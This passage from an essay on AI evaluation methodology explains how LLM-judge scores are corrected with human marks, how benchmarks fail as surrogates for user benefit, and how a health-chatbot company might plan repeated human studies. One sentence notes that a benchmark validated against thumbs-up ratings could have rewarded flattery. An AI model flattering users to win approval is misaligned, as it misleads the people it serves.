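The variance with human scores alone is var(Y)/n. So with the best weight and a very large automated sample, the combined estimate is as precise as one from human scores alone with a sample 1/(1 − r²) times as large.

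| Correlation r | Value of the human sample | Human results needed to match 1,000 without automated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.25 times | 800 |
| 0.63 | 1.7 times | 600 |
| 0.71 | 2 times | 500 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 times | 190 |

In ChatBench, AI-alone accuracy correlated at about 0.45 with users' accuracy, and the trained simulator reached 0.63 for GPT-4o. Hardt's limit for a judge no better than the model under test corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. A developer needs a much better judge than that to make most of the human work unnecessary.

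Preference votes are hard to predict this well. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If every comparison had a winner and wins were evenly split, the correlation between its choices and people's would be about 0.37, and each human vote combined with its predictions would be worth 1.16 votes without them.

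Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six machine translation datasets in which people had already scored translations from 11 to 17 systems. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores, keeping human scores for 20 to 200 source texts and automated scores for 800 more. They then checked whether the resulting confidence intervals contained the difference between systems found in the full human data.

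Intervals based only on scores from an LLM-based metric were right about 30% of the time, when they should have been right 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were right close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone. Gao and colleagues also concluded that researchers should compare systems on the same texts, because using different texts for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimates by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

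The method has conditions that are easy to break. Doctors must mark a random sample, because a sample of conversations that somebody found worrying would give the wrong correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers must not train the judge on the same human results they use to correct it, because the judge's errors would then look smaller than they are. Most versions also assume that earlier votes do not influence which models people compare next. Leaderboards sometimes break this assumption to reduce the number of votes they need, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to allow this.

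The correction also accounts only for what the human score measures. In the example, it adjusts the judge's scores to match those of doctors who read transcripts, but it doesn't make a simulated patient more realistic or show whether a real one would follow the advice. To correct for that, researchers need human and automated results on the same cases, such as medical scenarios, each with the success rate of the people who tried it. The Oxford trial had 1,298 participants but only ten scenarios, too few for a useful correction.

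### A new correction for each model

Once doctors have found that the judge scores a model 7 points too high, a developer may want to subtract 7 from the next model's score as well. This works only if the judge makes the same average error on both models. If the new model writes more confidently and the judge scores it 12 points too high, its corrected score is still 5 points too high, which could be enough to rank the wrong model first.

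*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a worse error in a real comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Both answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The exam has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare the estimates with the truth. The table shows results with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Biology | Mathematics |
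|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge without correction | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Separate correction for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Sharing one correction between the models therefore gave a worse result than using no correction, and the confidence interval of −49.3 to −19.4 made the wrong conclusion look certain. Separate corrections, calculated with PPI++, put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead, so no method worked well with such a poor judge.

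The shared correction in the table uses a different formula, based on how often the judge recognises right answers and how often it recognises wrong ones. Researchers can reuse the correction if those two rates are the same for every model. Fiedler recommends checking this with human marks for each model, so reusing the correction saves less human work. A small check may also miss a real change. In the example with doctors, if the two judgements agree on 85% of conversations, the error measured on 100 new conversations would have a margin of about 7.5 percentage points either way.

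### Benchmarks as surrogate outcomes

A developer would need fewer human studies if a better benchmark score were itself good evidence that users would benefit. Medical trials use surrogate outcomes in this way, for example by measuring cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks. A surrogate can mislead even when it predicts illness well. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. When researchers tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

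*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this lesson to AI products. Developers usually validate a test by showing that its judge agrees with people about individual answers, or that the test ranks models as people do. Schultzberg argues that neither result justifies releasing a change without trying it with users, because the developer needs to know whether changes that raise the score also improve the outcome for users.

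A correlation across models between benchmark scores and benefits to people doesn't establish that raising a model's score will make it more helpful. Suppose larger models do better on MedQA and also give patients more useful advice, because size improves both. A developer then trains one model on exam-style questions, and its MedQA score rises by five points. The correlation is no reason to expect that patients will benefit, because the score rose through exam-style training rather than an increase in size.

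Opinions can also fail as surrogates. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers reconsidered which tests to order after getting advice from a language model, and had a higher opinion of the notes written with its help. But they did not get better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

To validate a benchmark as a surrogate, a developer needs a record of many past changes, with the effect of each on the benchmark and on users in a randomised test. Both estimates contain sampling error, which makes the link look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, the benchmark explains 60% of the variation in user outcomes, but a simple analysis of the noisy results would find only 24%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how large the errors are.

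The developer can then set a rule for new changes. In the example, to keep the risk of error to at most 10%, the developer would release a change without a user test if the score rose by at least 2.94 points and drop it if the score fell by at least 3.02. This rule would release 14% of changes and reject 6%. The other 80% would still need a user test, even though the link is fairly strong and the rule assumes that the developer knows it exactly. In simulations where the developer had to estimate the link from 100 past changes and aimed for a 5% risk, a fifth of the resulting rules exceeded that risk.

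Schultzberg also tried the procedure on 183 real headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, so the rule required a user test for every change. The weak link is unsurprising because clarity and clicks are different goals, but the example shows that the procedure can detect a useless surrogate.

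A benchmark that predicts user outcomes for one kind of change may not do so for another. It might predict the effect of better medical knowledge but not of a friendlier tone, so developers should define the kinds of change before looking at the results. They also have to keep checking the benchmark against user outcomes, because once they release high-scoring changes without user tests, they stop collecting the data that would show it no longer predicts them. Schultzberg proposes choosing some of these changes at random and testing them on users.

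The user outcome has to be worth predicting. If OpenAI had validated a benchmark against thumbs-up ratings in early 2025, it might have judged a test that rewarded flattery to be an excellent surrogate.

### Designs for repeated releases

A platform trial is a medical study design that tests several treatments under one permanent protocol. Researchers add new treatments as they appear, drop those that fail, and compare each with a shared control group. The British RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way. If two chatbots came out at the same time, two separate trials would need four groups of participants, while a platform trial would need three. The ethics approval, scenarios and recruitment system would also be in place before the next release.

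*StudentBench*, the comparison of AI and human tutors, came close to this design by adding new AI tutors to an ongoing study. Because users' skills change, researchers who do this should compare each new model mainly with controls recruited at the same time.

A standing panel is a group of people who agree to take part repeatedly. It saves recruitment time and lets researchers follow changes in the same person, but members become unusually practised or leave. METR saw this attrition on a small scale when only ten of its original 16 developers returned for the second experiment. Replacing part of the panel each year and testing some newcomers alongside it can reduce both problems.

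Other proposals come from the 16 experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues. One expert pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, because they can't serve everybody at once. If the order depends on server capacity or region, researchers can treat the release as a natural experiment and compare people who already have the new system with those still waiting. If paying customers or enthusiasts get it first, the groups differ from the start and the comparison is much weaker.

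| Design | Use on AI so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform trial | Partly tried: *StudentBench* added new tutors as they appeared | Users change, so old control groups go out of date |
| Standing panel | Partly tried: some METR developers took part twice | Members leave or become unusually skilled |
| Phased release | Tried: Carnegie Mellon gave half a class access to AI tools earlier | Many product releases reach everyone within days |
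| Shared task library | Partly tried: two teams had people play tau-bench's customers | Developers may train models on the tasks |
| Guaranteed model snapshots | Proposed: dated versions exist, but companies can withdraw them | The public may be using another version |

The experts suggested that organisations share the cost of writing a task library, since researchers now have to invent new tasks for each study. Paskov and colleagues warn that a shared library might lead researchers to settle on what is easy to measure. A guaranteed snapshot, which is unnecessary for open-weight models, would require a company to keep one version of its model available until a study ends, perhaps through a secure research service.

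Some of the experts' remedies need no help from AI companies. Researchers can measure how skilled participants are with AI before assigning them to groups, or give everyone the same short training. After the study, they can offer an amnesty so that people in the control group can admit to using a forbidden chatbot without losing their pay. They can also test the instructions on AI agents before recruiting anyone. These are practitioners' suggestions, and the interviews don't show how well each one works.

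### A plan for the health chatbot

Suppose a company updates its health chatbot every two months. The following plan combines human studies and benchmarks on three timescales. The numbers are illustrative but large enough to support the decisions.

| When | What runs | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | 10,000 conversations with simulated patients, marked by an LLM judge, and a fixed set of dangerous cases | Doctors mark another 400 conversations |
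| Every quarter | A randomised study with invented illnesses, comparing the current chatbot, Llama 3 and people's usual sources | 3,240 members of the public |
| Every year | A study of patients with their own symptoms, with interviews and a later check of their medical records | Several hundred patients, with clinicians supervising |

The tests for every release take a few days. If a doctor spends five minutes on each conversation, the 400 conversations take about 33 hours and cost $5,000 at $150 an hour. At the agreement rate assumed earlier, they would be equivalent to about 640 human marks. The company should also run some of the test messages through its public website or app, since scores there can differ from scores through the API.

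The company should fix any dangerous advice that these tests reveal before release, without waiting for a human study.

The quarterly study is a platform trial with 1,080 people in each group, enough to detect a rise in correct decisions from 44% to 50%. Paying participants $3 each costs about $9,700. Llama 3 stays in the trial as the fixed model, which helps researchers detect changes in people's habits. The study should use about 200 scenarios instead of ten, with about five people per scenario in each group. Researchers can then measure how well simulated patients predict which scenarios cause trouble. They should also read a random sample of transcripts and record where each failure occurred, from the first message to the final decision.

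The yearly study covers what invented illnesses leave out, such as fear, existing conditions and what happens after the conversation. Its interviews and records also provide new scenarios for the other tests. For example, if patients often ask about a drug they have stopped taking, the next year's benchmark should include such questions.

The company should start a human study without waiting for the next quarter if the gap between the judge and the doctors moves by more than 6 points from one release to the next. With 400 marks per release, a change this large would happen by chance about once in 40 releases. It would mean that the new model's answers differ in a way the judge scores incorrectly, so the automated results are no longer comparable with the old ones. The company should also start early if the chatbot begins asking far more questions or gains access to medical records, since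 people may then use it differently.

Both triggers could miss a problem, so the company should also pick one release a year at random for an immediate human study.

The plan will take a long time to validate the benchmark as a surrogate. Quarterly studies produce about four pairs of benchmark and user effects a year, so collecting 100 would take 25 years. The company could collect them faster by adding randomised tests of smaller changes among its users, or by pooling results with other companies that measure the same outcome. Until the benchmark is validated, a higher automated score is not a good reason to skip the quarterly study.

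### Weak evidence behind strong numbers

A company could use this plan to make weak evidence look strong. A report based on "10,000 conversations and 20 patient interviews" sounds like a large study of patients, although no patients took part in the 10,000 conversations. A combined score can mislead in the same way. If the chatbot scores 95% on an exam and its users make the right decision 44% of the time, the average is about 70%, which describes neither result.

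The company should therefore report each result separately, with the number of participants, and decide in advance what would stop a release. If chatbot users do worse than people using a search engine, no exam score should offset that result.

Prediction-powered inference offers some protection, because its margin of error depends on the human sample. With 400 human marks and a correlation of 0.9, even ten million automated conversations can't make the estimate more precise than about 2,100 human marks would. But the margin covers only sampling error. If doctors judge the transcripts by a standard that has little to do with patients' health, the estimate will be a poor measure of health, however small its margin of error.

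Outsiders also need a way to check the work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* ties the strength of a claim to how far others can verify it. Researchers should first disclose what they did, then share their data and code, and have an independent party confirm that the code produces the published results. The strongest claims also need repeat analyses or new data. The company behind the health chatbot could publish its release rules before each quarterly study and let an outside team analyse the results.

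Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. Agreement between the studies is less reassuring if they share a weakness. For example, a simulation and a user study built from the same scenarios may agree closely because they leave out the same illnesses. At least one study should therefore let patients describe their own illnesses.
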